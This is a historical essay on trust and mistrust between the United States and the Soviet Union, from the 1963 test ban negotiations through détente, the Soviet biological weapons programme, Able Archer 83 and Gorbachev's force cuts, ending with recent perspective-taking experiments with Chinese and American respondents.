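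Kennedy was more flexible than his public position suggested. Burr and Montford report that he had authorised William Foster, the head of his arms control agency, to settle for five inspections a year. The Soviets would not discuss any number above three. On 15 April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a single quota to cover several years. Their joint letter, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), gave no figure, but a press report in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev did not accept it.

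Other terms also remained open, such as how the inspections would work. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections first and thought the rest would be easy, but Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to settle most of the other terms first. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty.

### What stood in the way of a complete ban

Confusion over Dean's words probably did less damage than it first appears. Kennedy tried to clear it up in December and again in April, when he wrote of an "honest misunderstanding" in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. Neither side changed its number of inspections as a result. In the National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk*, a partial transcript of a White House tape, the president's brother Robert said that Khrushchev couldn't understand why Washington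 refused two or three inspections, and that Washington couldn't understand why he wouldn't go up to seven.

Khrushchev objected mainly to spying. A Soviet message passed to Robert Kennedy that month, published by the U.S. Department of State as *Message From the Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the Soviet Ambassador*, called two or three inspections "a substantial maximum". In it, the Soviets asked why they should let the Americans spy as a reward for signing a treaty that was in both sides' interests. In July Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. When Harriman assured him that the inspectors would not be spies, he compared them to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested having someone stay in the room to watch the cat, but Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the person looked away.

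This mistrust is hard to call a misperception. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. The KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given the West important information about Soviet strategic forces. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. A weaker state has good reason to hide its weakness, although it would fear exposure less if it trusted its rival not to take advantage.

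US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the United States would run a greater risk without a test ban treaty than with one. He had advised Kennedy in 1962 that a complete ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in weapons design. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed and wanted to continue testing to preserve American superiority. Their opposition would have doomed a treaty in the Senate. Because their objection was partly a preference for testing, better Soviet intentions would not have removed it entirely. Domestic opposition from senators who feared Soviet cheating, however, was largely a result of mistrust.

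Khrushchev had trouble at home too. Llewellyn Thompson, Kennedy's adviser on Soviet affairs, suspected that the Soviet military had accepted three inspections only reluctantly. In *Memorandum from Thompson to Rusk, April 5*, he speculated that Khrushchev had pressed them into it, perhaps sincerely believing that this would secure agreement. If so, Khrushchev could hardly ask the military to accept more. In their message to Robert Kennedy, the Soviets complained that Washington expected Moscow to adjust its position to suit one senator in April and another in May.

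Alliances complicated the talks but explain less of the failure over inspections. Moscow feared that American plans for a shared NATO nuclear force would eventually give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. China and France were determined to keep testing whatever the superpowers signed. Washington avoided the non-aggression pact that Khrushchev wanted alongside a test ban because it could have divided NATO over Germany. Despite these problems, the superpowers agreed to the treaty of August 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers conducted them routinely.

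Larson's case is stronger here than in 1953–55, since both governments said they wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests and the gap between them was small. But the lowest number of inspections Kennedy is known to have authorised was five, and the highest Khrushchev offered was three. Nobody has shown that both men would have accepted four, let alone the Senate and the Soviet army.

### Did leaders have a real choice?

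Historians can't test how a more trusting Khrushchev would have acted in 1963, but when a government answers the same offer on different dates, its answers give some evidence of what changed its mind. The West proposed partial nuclear test bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected them all before accepting one in July 1963. Fear of inspectors can't explain his refusal in September 1961, because that proposal relied on each country's own detection equipment. He had just begun a large series of tests and presumably wanted to finish it.

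By April 1963 Khrushchev's government was saying that further tests would add almost nothing. His quarrel with China had also worsened, and a treaty would help to isolate Beijing. These changes in his interests could explain why he accepted a treaty, even if trust had not grown. Larson's side can point to Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June, in which he called for better relations and promised not to resume atmospheric testing unless others did so. Khrushchev praised it as the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt, and three weeks later he publicly proposed a partial ban. The timing fits both explanations, and both may be partly right.

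A deeper objection is that leaders had too little freedom for a real opportunity to exist. In *For the Soul of Mankind*, the historian Melvyn Leffler examines five moments when tension might have eased, including the years after Stalin's death and the aftermath of the Cuban crisis. He argues that leaders knew the dangers of treating every gain for one side as a loss for the other, but that the international system severely limited what they could do. Reeves, in a review of the book, finds this hard to reconcile with the idea of missed opportunities, and asks whether there were really any chances for peace if leaders had little choice but to act as they did.

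One reply is that the limits were partly in the leaders' minds. Reeves herself describes the leaders in Leffler's account as trapped in ideological prisons of their own making. If what trapped them was false beliefs about the enemy, Larson can say that this is the mistrust she is writing about. But a belief that nobody in power could have given up is as real a barrier as a hostile Senate. The reply works only where someone with influence saw an alternative at the time and had some chance of acting on it. Churchill saw one in 1953 but could not persuade Washington. McNamara and Kennedy were much better placed to act ten years later.

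Leaders could sometimes overcome resistance within their own governments. Eisenhower overrode his defence officials in March 1960, and Kennedy persuaded the Joint Chiefs to support the partial test ban in 1963, after which the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. But the Chiefs made their support conditional on continued testing, which a complete ban would have prohibited.

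## Why did the agreements of 1972 not produce lasting trust?

After backing down over Cuba in 1962, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles for a decade until it had roughly caught up with the United States. President Nixon wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and Leonid Brezhnev wanted Washington to treat his country as an equal. They met in Moscow from 22 to 30 May 1972 and signed the agreements that made détente official. By the end of 1979, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and American officials were again describing Soviet policy as expansionist.

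### What the two governments signed

The table includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which both governments had signed that April.

| Agreement | What it restricted | How each side could check on the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty** | Missile defences, to two sites each with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites |
| **SALT I Interim Agreement** | Numbers of launchers for long-range missiles, for five years | Satellites |
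| **Basic Principles of Relations** | Conduct in general, without numbers or definitions | No agreed standard |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | All development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspections |

The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, with 1,618 silos against 1,054 and up to 950 submarine launch tubes against 710, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Pentagon's official history, the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, attributes the gap to the American lead in accuracy and in MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that can each be aimed at a different target. The agreement did not limit warheads, MIRVs or bombers, and both sides could replace old missiles with better ones. An official account published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes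 it as "essentially a holding action" while the two governments negotiated a fuller agreement.

The Basic Principles were a twelve-point declaration on how the superpowers would behave. Malik and Bush (1972), the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations, circulated the text in *Letter dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*. The declaration's second point rules out "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly". The text does not define "advantage", and almost any success in a rivalry might count as one.

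### Two readings of one clause

Brezhnev told Nixon at their first meeting that the declaration was "the most important document" of the summit. Bowen finds that Soviet leaders saw it as American recognition of their political equality, and that it helped Brezhnev win over hardliners who disliked his concessions on arms. Soviet leaders expected the superpowers to manage regional crises together and to keep local disputes from damaging their overall relations.

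Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, took much less interest in the declaration. Kissinger told Nixon in April that it should set out how the superpowers would deal with each other "without suggesting political cooperation". William Rogers, the Secretary of State, did not know about it until the summit.

American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* describes the declaration as a Soviet draft that the Americans accepted without significant changes. Bowen agrees that Kissinger accepted most of the Soviet wording, but attributes the clause on unilateral advantage to the Americans. Nixon wanted to stop the Soviet Union from supporting revolutions in the non-communist world while claiming a right under the "Brezhnev Doctrine" to keep communist governments in power by force.

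The Soviet side used the clause differently. In February 1973, Georgy Arbatov, who directed the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States, welcomed the renunciation of unilateral advantage as a contrast to the American belief in "military superiority" and "positions of strength" (*Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*). So each government thought the clause mainly restricted the other.

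Neither side had much reason to be surprised. In the communiqué from the same summit, the Soviets declared their solidarity with the "just struggle" of the peoples of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, while the United States was bombing North Vietnam.

### The decline, 1973–1979

In June 1973 Brezhnev visited the United States, and the two governments signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war that built on the Basic Principles. Four months later, on 6 October, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned a few days earlier that war was coming and flew Soviet families out of both countries, but they did not alert Washington. However, Brezhnev had warned Nixon in June that war might break out in the Middle East without a settlement. After the war began, each superpower sent arms to the side it supported.

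The United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored a ceasefire in the Arab–Israeli war on 22 October 1973. When Israeli forces kept advancing, Brezhnev proposed that Soviet and American troops enforce it together and wrote that he might otherwise have to act alone. The United States put its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces, on alert. Kissinger then brokered the agreements that separated the armies, largely without the Soviet Union, and drew Egypt towards Washington. Americans could complain that the Soviets had concealed a coming war and threatened to intervene, and Soviet leaders that Kissinger had taken the kind of unilateral advantage both sides had renounced in 1972.

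Trade was the next disappointment. In the Basic Principles, the two governments had promised to promote commerce and not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. A trade agreement of October 1972 offered Soviet goods normal American tariffs, but Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik sponsored an amendment that made those tariffs depend on free emigration, chiefly for Soviet Jews. After the amendment became law on 3 January 1975, Moscow rejected the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

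The war in Angola did more damage. As Portugal withdrew in 1975, three movements fought for power. The Soviet Union armed one, the United States secretly funded the other two, and South Africa invaded in support of those two. Cuban troops with Soviet weapons won the war for the Soviet-backed movement, while Congress cut off the American money. Later research suggests that Fidel Castro sent the first combat troops without asking Moscow, but few Americans believed that at the time. In March 1976 President Ford announced that he would stop using the word "détente".

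In 1977 Somalia, then a Soviet client, invaded the Ogaden region of Ethiopia. The Soviet Union changed sides and airlifted arms to Ethiopia, and Cuba sent well over 10,000 troops. Soviet officials could fairly say they were helping a country repel an invasion. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, saw a second African war that Moscow had settled with Cuban soldiers. He later wrote that SALT lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden.

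Meanwhile the Soviet Union was replacing its missiles with larger and more accurate ones. Pentagon officials feared that a couple of hundred of these, with several warheads each, could destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Other Americans were less worried, and in 1972 the Joint Chiefs had judged such an attack "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

The SS-19 drew the sharpest complaints. The Interim Agreement capped launchers for "heavy" missiles, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. They limited increases in silo size to 15 per cent and set no limit on the missile inside. The United States had announced that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the existing light ones as heavy, and the Soviet Union had rejected this. To fit the SS-19, Soviet engineers then dug some silos deeper and used the space better.

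American officials discussed these complaints privately on 5 March 1975. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975), Kissinger told Ford that the Soviets' actions with the SS-19 were legal and that the planned American MX missile could use the same loophole. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger agreed that the Soviets had not violated the agreement. He said of unilateral statements, "They make you feel good, but not much else."

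The officials also discussed new Soviet silos that looked like launch-control centres but might in theory hold missiles. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Soviets had put in tunnels, underground buildings and electronics, which was a lot of money to spend if the silos were a disguise for cheating. A radar test worried the officials more because it came closer to a technical breach of the ABM Treaty, but an exception the Americans had written seemed to cover it. Senator Jackson was holding hearings on the same questions, and Kissinger thought Jackson was building a case against the next treaty.

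Carter and Brezhnev signed that treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, where a communist government had held power since the previous year, and Soviet forces killed its leader, Hafizullah Amin. Carter then asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

### The secret biological programme

The most serious Soviet breach of a 1972 agreement was the country's biological weapons program, which no American official could see. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the program at the end of 1971, while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the treaty that would ban such weapons. Britain's draft of the treaty had included inspections and a ban on research, but the superpowers left both out of the text they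 agreed on.

The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight factories stood ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if war approached. By 1990 Soviet scientists had successfully tested 13 agents. The weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe.

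Soviet leaders may have acted partly out of fear. National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the General Staff thought the military balance of the early 1970s heavily favoured the United States, and that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon had really ended the American programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory and complained that the visit was superficial. The FBI and the Army had made matters worse by using a double agent until mid-1971 to tell the Soviets that the United States still had a secret programme.

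Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this deception did not affect the decision. The Central Committee papers he cites, from 1986 to 1992, contain no mention of it. Fear is also a better explanation for why the programme began than for why it lasted, since Soviet intelligence never found an American equivalent in the two decades that followed. Money was another motive. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to persuade the leadership, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West and had learned that the Party would fund weapons more readily than medicines.

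When nobody can check whether states are keeping a promise, cheats are hard to catch and honest states have no good way to prove they have complied. The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks and let foreign reporters watch, but still got little credit in Moscow. Even imperfect inspections would probably have helped the American reputation and constrained the Soviet Union.

A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg writes that Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the programme and repeatedly denied it to George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher.

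### Four explanations

One explanation for the decline is that the agreements required too little of either side to reveal its motives. Almost any greedy state would have signed a declaration like the Basic Principles, so under the reassurance model, signing it should barely have raised trust.

The Interim Agreement gave each side little evidence that the other could be trusted, because each kept the weapons it cared about most. Cameron (2025) describes recent scholarship in which Washington used SALT to limit the Soviet numerical advantage while leaving its own technological advantage unrestricted. Soon after the summit, Nixon's government asked Congress to fund new strategic weapons (Pulcini, *The 1972 Moscow Summit*). Suspicious Soviet analysts had as much reason as American ones to discount the agreement.

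The ABM Treaty was a somewhat better signal of trustworthiness. A state that planned to strike first would lose more by giving up missile defences than a state that only feared attack, because it would need them against retaliation. But existing defences worked poorly, and Nixon had struggled to get the American system through Congress, so even a greedy state could have signed to save money.

The agreements required little of either side, which explains why trust did not rise, but not why relations became so bitter. The second explanation, that the two sides understood détente differently, partly accounts for the bitterness. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who took part in the SALT talks, argued in *Détente and Confrontation* that American leaders saw détente as a way to manage the Soviet Union's rise, while Soviet leaders saw it as a way to manage America's loss of superiority. *Managing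 U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (George, 1983) studied détente as an attempt to prevent crises and found that the Basic Principles gave a misleading appearance of agreement about rivalry in the Third World. Each government could then accuse the other of breaking a written promise, which made Angola look like bad faith as well as competition.

"Misunderstanding" is too innocent a word, though, because each side seems to have accepted vague language in the hope of holding the other to its own interpretation. Nixon wanted the clause because he knew that the Soviet Union backed revolutionary movements. Clearer wording might have avoided later recriminations, but probably because the two sides would have discovered in 1972 that they did not agree.

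The third explanation, domestic opposition, fits the trade dispute well. The chapter headings in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XV, Soviet Union* (2011) place the argument over emigration as early as September to December 1972, long before Angola. But Jackson was reacting to the heavy exit tax that the Soviet government had imposed on educated emigrants that August. Nixon also made his critics' work easier. Pulcini argues that his administration oversold the summit and never explained to the public that SALT would regulate the nuclear competition without ending it. Domestic opposition explains much less about Africa, where Congress restrained the United States and the Soviet Union went ahead.

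Critics of détente had a simpler explanation, that the Soviet Union was expansionist and used the agreements as cover. Their best evidence is the biological weapons programme, which Moscow expanded while the United States was dismantling its own. The interventions in Africa also fit, although both superpowers were seeking an advantage in Angola, and in Ethiopia Moscow was defending a client against invasion. The invasion of Afghanistan is more ambiguous than it looked at the time. Soviet leaders refused Afghan requests for troops in March 1979, and they invaded in December partly because they feared that Amin would turn to the United States. They were using force to keep what they had, much like the rival Glaser describes as both greedy and insecure.

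The first explanation probably accounts for most of the failure to build trust in 1972, and Soviet conduct probably accounts for much of the later loss of trust. The vague principles made that loss worse. Domestic opposition mattered most in ending economic cooperation, which had been one of the main reasons the Soviets wanted détente.

### What the three accounts make of détente

A rationalist would expect agreements that required little sacrifice to barely change what each state privately believed about the other's motives, and American documents fit this expectation. In July 1970 Kissinger warned Nixon that even after a SALT agreement the Soviets would go on seeking advantages in Europe and the Middle East, because they believed Washington valued the agreement too much to object. He took the same view of the Basic Principles two years later. After a decade of détente, RAND (1982) still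 found no consensus among the American political elite about the nature of the Soviet system. Kydd's basic model fits the episode poorly in one respect. In the model, both states know which acts count as cooperation, but the superpowers disagreed about whether arming a revolutionary movement broke the rules.

Larson's account includes two possible missed opportunities to build trust. Bowen judges that the Americans misread the Basic Principles, because Nixon and Kissinger barely considered what the document meant to Brezhnev. Brezhnev had gone ahead with the summit even though American bombing had damaged four Soviet ships in Haiphong harbour, and he offered to send his head of state to press Hanoi to negotiate. These were signs that he badly wanted better relations. But he also wanted trade, recognition and protection against a Chinese-American partnership, which a greedy leader could have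 wanted too.

The failure to ban MIRVs is the better candidate for a case of mistrust blocking a deal that both sides preferred, but it is still a poor example, because each government wanted the weapon more than it wanted the ban. A ban would have spared both sides the weapons that made their silos vulnerable, and the Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* calls the failure to restrict them the "MIRV-mistake". In 1970 the United States offered a ban that required on-site inspection, which it expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed one that allowed testing, so that it could catch up.

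The 1970s also test Larson's remedy of small, low-risk agreements. At Moscow the two governments agreed to cooperate on health, the environment, space and preventing naval accidents, and American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in July 1975. Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in large numbers that autumn. Larson could reply that Washington never pursued the consistent policy she has in mind, since Nixon kept trying to trade progress in one area for Soviet help in another. Still, neither side could learn much about what the other would do in Africa from its good conduct in public health.

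Nixon and Brezhnev met in person in three successive years before Nixon resigned in August 1974. Bowen finds no support in the Basic Principles case for the idea that meeting in person helps leaders read each other. Brezhnev told Nixon directly how much the document mattered to him, but Nixon continued to treat it as a bargaining tool. Wheeler could answer that the two men never formed a bond. This would be consistent with his theory, but it would mean that three summits and much mutual flattery were not enough to create one.

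The NSC minutes of March 1975 help distinguish between the accounts. American officials examined the evidence on the SS-19 and the mysterious silos and told one another that they had found loopholes and ambiguities. If distrust had made them misread Soviet conduct, as Larson's psychological argument suggests, they should have seen cheating. In public, opponents of the next treaty used the same facts to campaign against it. Larson also treats domestic politics as a separate source of distrust, and that part of her account fits 1975 better than her argument about misjudgment. The minutes don't settle how officials read Soviet aims in Africa, where they had no satellite photographs to check their guesses against.

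### What survived

Several arms agreements outlasted détente. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Carter, and then Reagan, agreed to observe the unratified SALT II as long as the Soviet Union also observed it. The United States did not drop that commitment until 1986.

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. It survived a Soviet breach, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that American satellites found in 1983 and that Moscow admitted in 1989 was illegal. It also survived the Reagan administration's attempt to reinterpret it to allow more testing in space. Each government could watch for a nationwide defence, which would take years to build, and neither had a system good enough to justify provoking the other into building more missiles. They could therefore keep the treaty while thinking very badly of each other. The United States withdrew in June 2002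 because it had come to want the defences that the treaty prohibited, even though its relations with Moscow were far warmer than in 1983.

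## Can leaders recognise that their own side looks threatening?

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 convinced that Moscow had gained more from détente than Washington had. He also assumed, as he later admitted in his memoir, *An American Life*, that Soviet leaders knew the United States would never strike first. In the spiral model, such assumptions add to hostility.

Booth and Wheeler call the ability to escape this assumption "security dilemma sensibility". A leader who has it understands that a rival may be acting from fear, which his own side may have provoked. Their definition requires the intention to understand this as well as the capacity.

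*'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008) recounts Herbert Butterfield's 1951 argument that statesmen had no prospect of overcoming mutual suspicion, because they can't enter into the other side's "counter-fear". John Herz put more weight on the situation than on this failure of imagination. He argued that groups with nobody to protect them must "kill or perish", so their fear of each other may be accurate. The article takes its title from Herz, who thought leaders could at least try to see things from the other side.

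### Fear, and the cause of fear

The two parts of the definition have different practical effects. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his rival is security-seeking, and then learns that it has put its bombers on alert. He thinks 60 per cent of greedy states would do this. If he regards his own side as obviously harmless, he may think only 10 per cent of security-seeking states would do it, and his estimate falls to about 14 per cent. But if he realises that his own recent exercise looked like preparation for war, he may think half of all security-seeking states would do it, and his estimate falls only to about 45 per cent. He has reasoned correctly in both cases, and the estimates differ only because of how he thinks his own side looks.

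A leader may also see that the rival is afraid but attribute the fear to paranoia. He won't mistake the rival's alert for aggression, but he will see no reason to change his own exercises, and he will probably expect a few reassuring words to be enough.

Leaders do not need to sympathise with an adversary to recognise that their own side looks threatening. Psychologists distinguish perspective-taking (working out how another person sees things) from empathic concern (caring about that person). Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, describes a Canadian experiment in which pairs of participants played out an arms race against an "enemy". When both players were good at taking the other's perspective, the pair earned more and reached more peaceful outcomes. Pairs with more empathy had fewer peaceful outcomes, and empathetic individuals tended to lose.

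Leaders also don't need to trust a rival to recognise that their own side looks threatening to it. A leader can understand that a rival is afraid and still judge it greedy. In Booth and Wheeler's terms, he faces a dilemma of interpretation about the rival's motives and then a dilemma of response. Once he has decided that the rival is a definite threat, they say, he has a "strategic challenge" rather than a security dilemma. This distinction is a little too simple, because Stalin's Soviet Union was probably both greedy and insecure, and a leader who has correctly identified such a rival as a threat still needs to know what frightens it. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon official, takes this position on the United States and China in Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*. He wants both governments to pay attention to how they provoke each other,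 although he doubts that either has purely defensive aims.

According to the review *Trusting enemies*, Wheeler's later work treats security dilemma sensibility as a precondition for trust between leaders. It gives each leader some sense of whether the other's intentions are peaceful, but a leader may conclude that they are not.

### What Reagan learned in November 1983

By the autumn of 1983, Soviet leaders had several reasons for alarm. In March Reagan had called their country an evil empire and announced a programme to build a missile shield. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, a few minutes' flight from Soviet territory. On 1 September Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and the US government reacted furiously.

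NATO then held Able Archer 83, a five-day annual exercise in which its headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. It ended on 11 November. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) describes the scenario, in which Soviet and American clients fought in Yemen, Syria and Iran before the Soviet Union overran Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. The exercise finished with a simulated nuclear attack by NATO.

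Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, had reported that Soviet leaders were increasingly afraid of an attack. Accounts differ on when the news about Able Archer reached Reagan. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled in 2009 that he and Reagan had discussed the Soviet reaction several times while travelling in Asia from 8 to 14 November. According to the Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review*, Reagan was unaware of the danger until a briefing on 18 November. McFarlane was speaking 26 years later, so his dates may be wrong.

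Reagan's diary is better evidence of what he thought. On 16 November he discussed with George Shultz, the Secretary of State, how to set up a direct channel to the Soviets outside the bureaucracy. Two days later he wrote that the Soviets were "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them, without being "in any way soft on them", that nobody there intended to attack. He also asked what on earth the Soviets had that anyone would want.

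This shows the first part of the sensibility very clearly and the second part hardly at all. Reagan saw that the Soviets were afraid, but by calling them "paranoid" he attributed the fear to their minds rather than to his missiles or speeches. His question at the end suggests that he still found the idea of American aggression absurd.

Reagan went further in his memoir, writing that he had been surprised to learn how many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were genuinely afraid of the United States. An opinion article in the Bangor Daily News (2013) cites his diary and memoir as proof that the war scare changed his mind. But the memoir appeared in 1990, after several friendly meetings with Gorbachev, and Reagan may have remembered his earlier thoughts as more generous than they were.

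Reagan's new understanding did not make him trust the Soviets. On 20 December, after a meeting about Soviet compliance with arms treaties, he wrote in his diary that there was no question the Soviets were breaking them. He added that some of the treaties were so ambiguous that the case might not stand up in court.

In a televised address on relations with the Soviet Union on 16 January 1984, Reagan said that the two countries' most important common interest was to avoid war, and he called for talks on reducing arms. He ended by imagining a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding that they had much in common. He was less conciliatory about Soviet alarm. He suggested that Soviet leaders had been speaking so harshly because America's recovery had surprised them, and he called talk of an increased danger of war understandable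 but profoundly mistaken. He did not concede in public that American conduct might have frightened anyone.

Like any promise, the address was also a weak signal. Two days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, harshly attacked American policy at a conference in Stockholm.

### How serious was the war scare?

Kaplan (2021) uses documents released by the State Department's historians to argue that the superpowers came closer to nuclear war that November than historians had known. He writes that top Soviet leaders took the exercise for the real thing. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990 and concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Both Kaplan and the board cite evidence that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert.

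The historian Simon Miles thinks the 1983 war scare is largely a myth. Using the political, military and intelligence archives of the Eastern bloc, Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found that Warsaw Pact observers followed Able Archer calmly. According to Miles, Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack, was nowhere near operational in November 1983, though many accounts treat it as the source of the panic. Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, later said that he had celebrated the anniversary of the October Revolution as planned and had known nothing of any alert.

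Gordievsky's own account partly supports the sceptics. He said KGB officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then find its own fears repeated in those reports. This would explain how Gordievsky could honestly describe an atmosphere of fear even if no one in the Kremlin expected war that week.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Commanders may put aircraft on alert as a precaution while their political leaders remain calm, so evidence of an alert doesn't show that the Politburo was close to ordering a strike. Miles's evidence concerns one exercise and one intelligence programme. Soviet leaders could have watched Able Archer calmly and still been afraid of what the Pershing missiles would allow the United States to do in a crisis. They were probably not about to launch a war, but they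 quite likely feared American intentions more than most Americans thought possible.

American intelligence was poorly placed to judge whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. In a declassified assessment published by the National Security Archive, American analysts acknowledged they had implicitly assumed that Soviet assessments were much like their own. They wrote that they did "not know what would convince them" that an American strike was imminent. In May 1984 a special intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of imminent war, and many officials thought the Soviet talk of war was propaganda to stop the missile deployments.

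If Miles is right, Reagan became more understanding partly because of an exaggerated report. His diary entry still wasn't foolish, since the sensibility only requires a leader to consider what role fear might be playing. But this means a rival can exploit the sensibility by pretending to be afraid.

### Did the scare change American policy?

In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer dates Reagan's change of course to the January 1984 speech, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, and attributes it largely to his growing fear of accidental nuclear war. She points to Able Archer, a briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that left Reagan depressed when he saw it in October 1983.

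American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* objects that Reagan was more flexible before November than Fischer allows. In the spring of 1983, hardline advisers backed the "evil empire" speech and the missile shield, while Shultz disliked both and wanted more contact with Moscow. Reagan listened to both camps. He had met privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in February, and his directive on Soviet policy, dated 17 January 1983, already listed negotiation among its aims.

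Reagan had other reasons to change his tone in January 1984. He was about to run for re-election, and he believed, as he said in the speech, that his military build-up now allowed him to negotiate from strength.

Reagan's weapons policy changed very little. The first Pershing missiles reached West Germany within days of his diary entry, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles, and work on the missile shield continued. A leader who fully accepted that these programmes were frightening the Soviets might still have gone ahead, because NATO had promised the deployment in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles. But Reagan doesn't seem to have weighed the choice in those terms.

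The war scare probably made Reagan more eager to reassure the Soviets, and to do it quickly. His diary entries of 16 and 18 November, in which he planned a private channel and a small group of experts on the Soviet Union, fit Fischer's timing well. The scare did not give him the idea of negotiating, and there is little sign that it led him to give up anything the Soviets feared.

### Gorbachev's version

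Booth and Wheeler's main example of security dilemma sensibility is Gorbachev. They argue that he came to understand how Soviet forces threatened the West, and that he tried to reduce Western fear by offering to remove the most threatening of those forces. He drew on the idea of "common security", which holds that rivals in the nuclear age can be safe only together. If Booth and Wheeler are right about him, Butterfield was wrong to think that no leader could enter into a rival's fear.

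Gorbachev recognised that his own country looked threatening. In his memoirs he condemned his predecessors' decision to deploy SS-20 missiles, which had led NATO to deploy Pershing missiles in Europe. The cuts he announced in December 1988 included six tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. Armies need such units mainly to attack, so he was cutting the forces that worried Western planners most.

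The choice of units is better evidence than the size of the cuts, because a government that only wanted to save money could have disbanded units at home that nobody in the West feared. Even so, the Soviet economy was in trouble, and the savings made the whole policy more attractive. Gorbachev may also have found it easier than Reagan to act on a rival's fear, if Chernyaev was right that Gorbachev did not expect an attack.

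### Does taking the rival's view reduce escalation?

In 2024, Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published a survey experiment with members of the public in China and the United States. According to Abbe, they collected the data in 2016 and used two imagined military confrontations, one in the South China Sea and the other around Hawaii, so that each country had one close to home. Respondents judged the motives of both sides and said how they wanted their own government to act, some of them after being asked to consider how the other side saw the situation.

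Chinese and American respondents each thought their own country was acting defensively and the other offensively. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions. Considering the other side's view made Americans more willing to reciprocate when China de-escalated, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate when the United States de-escalated, because they took this as weakness. The researchers conclude that scholars have overstated the calming effects of empathy.

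The likely explanation is that people who try to take a rival's perspective have to use what they already believe about the rival. Someone who thinks the United States wants to dominate Asia and imagines being an American official will imagine wanting to dominate Asia. Abbe reports a similar pattern among students in Zhejiang province who played a game with money. Taking a partner's perspective led them to send more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive.

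American views of China have hardened since 2016, and Abbe thinks Americans might now react more as the Chinese respondents did. If so, the difference between the two countries had less to do with culture than with how threatened each public felt.

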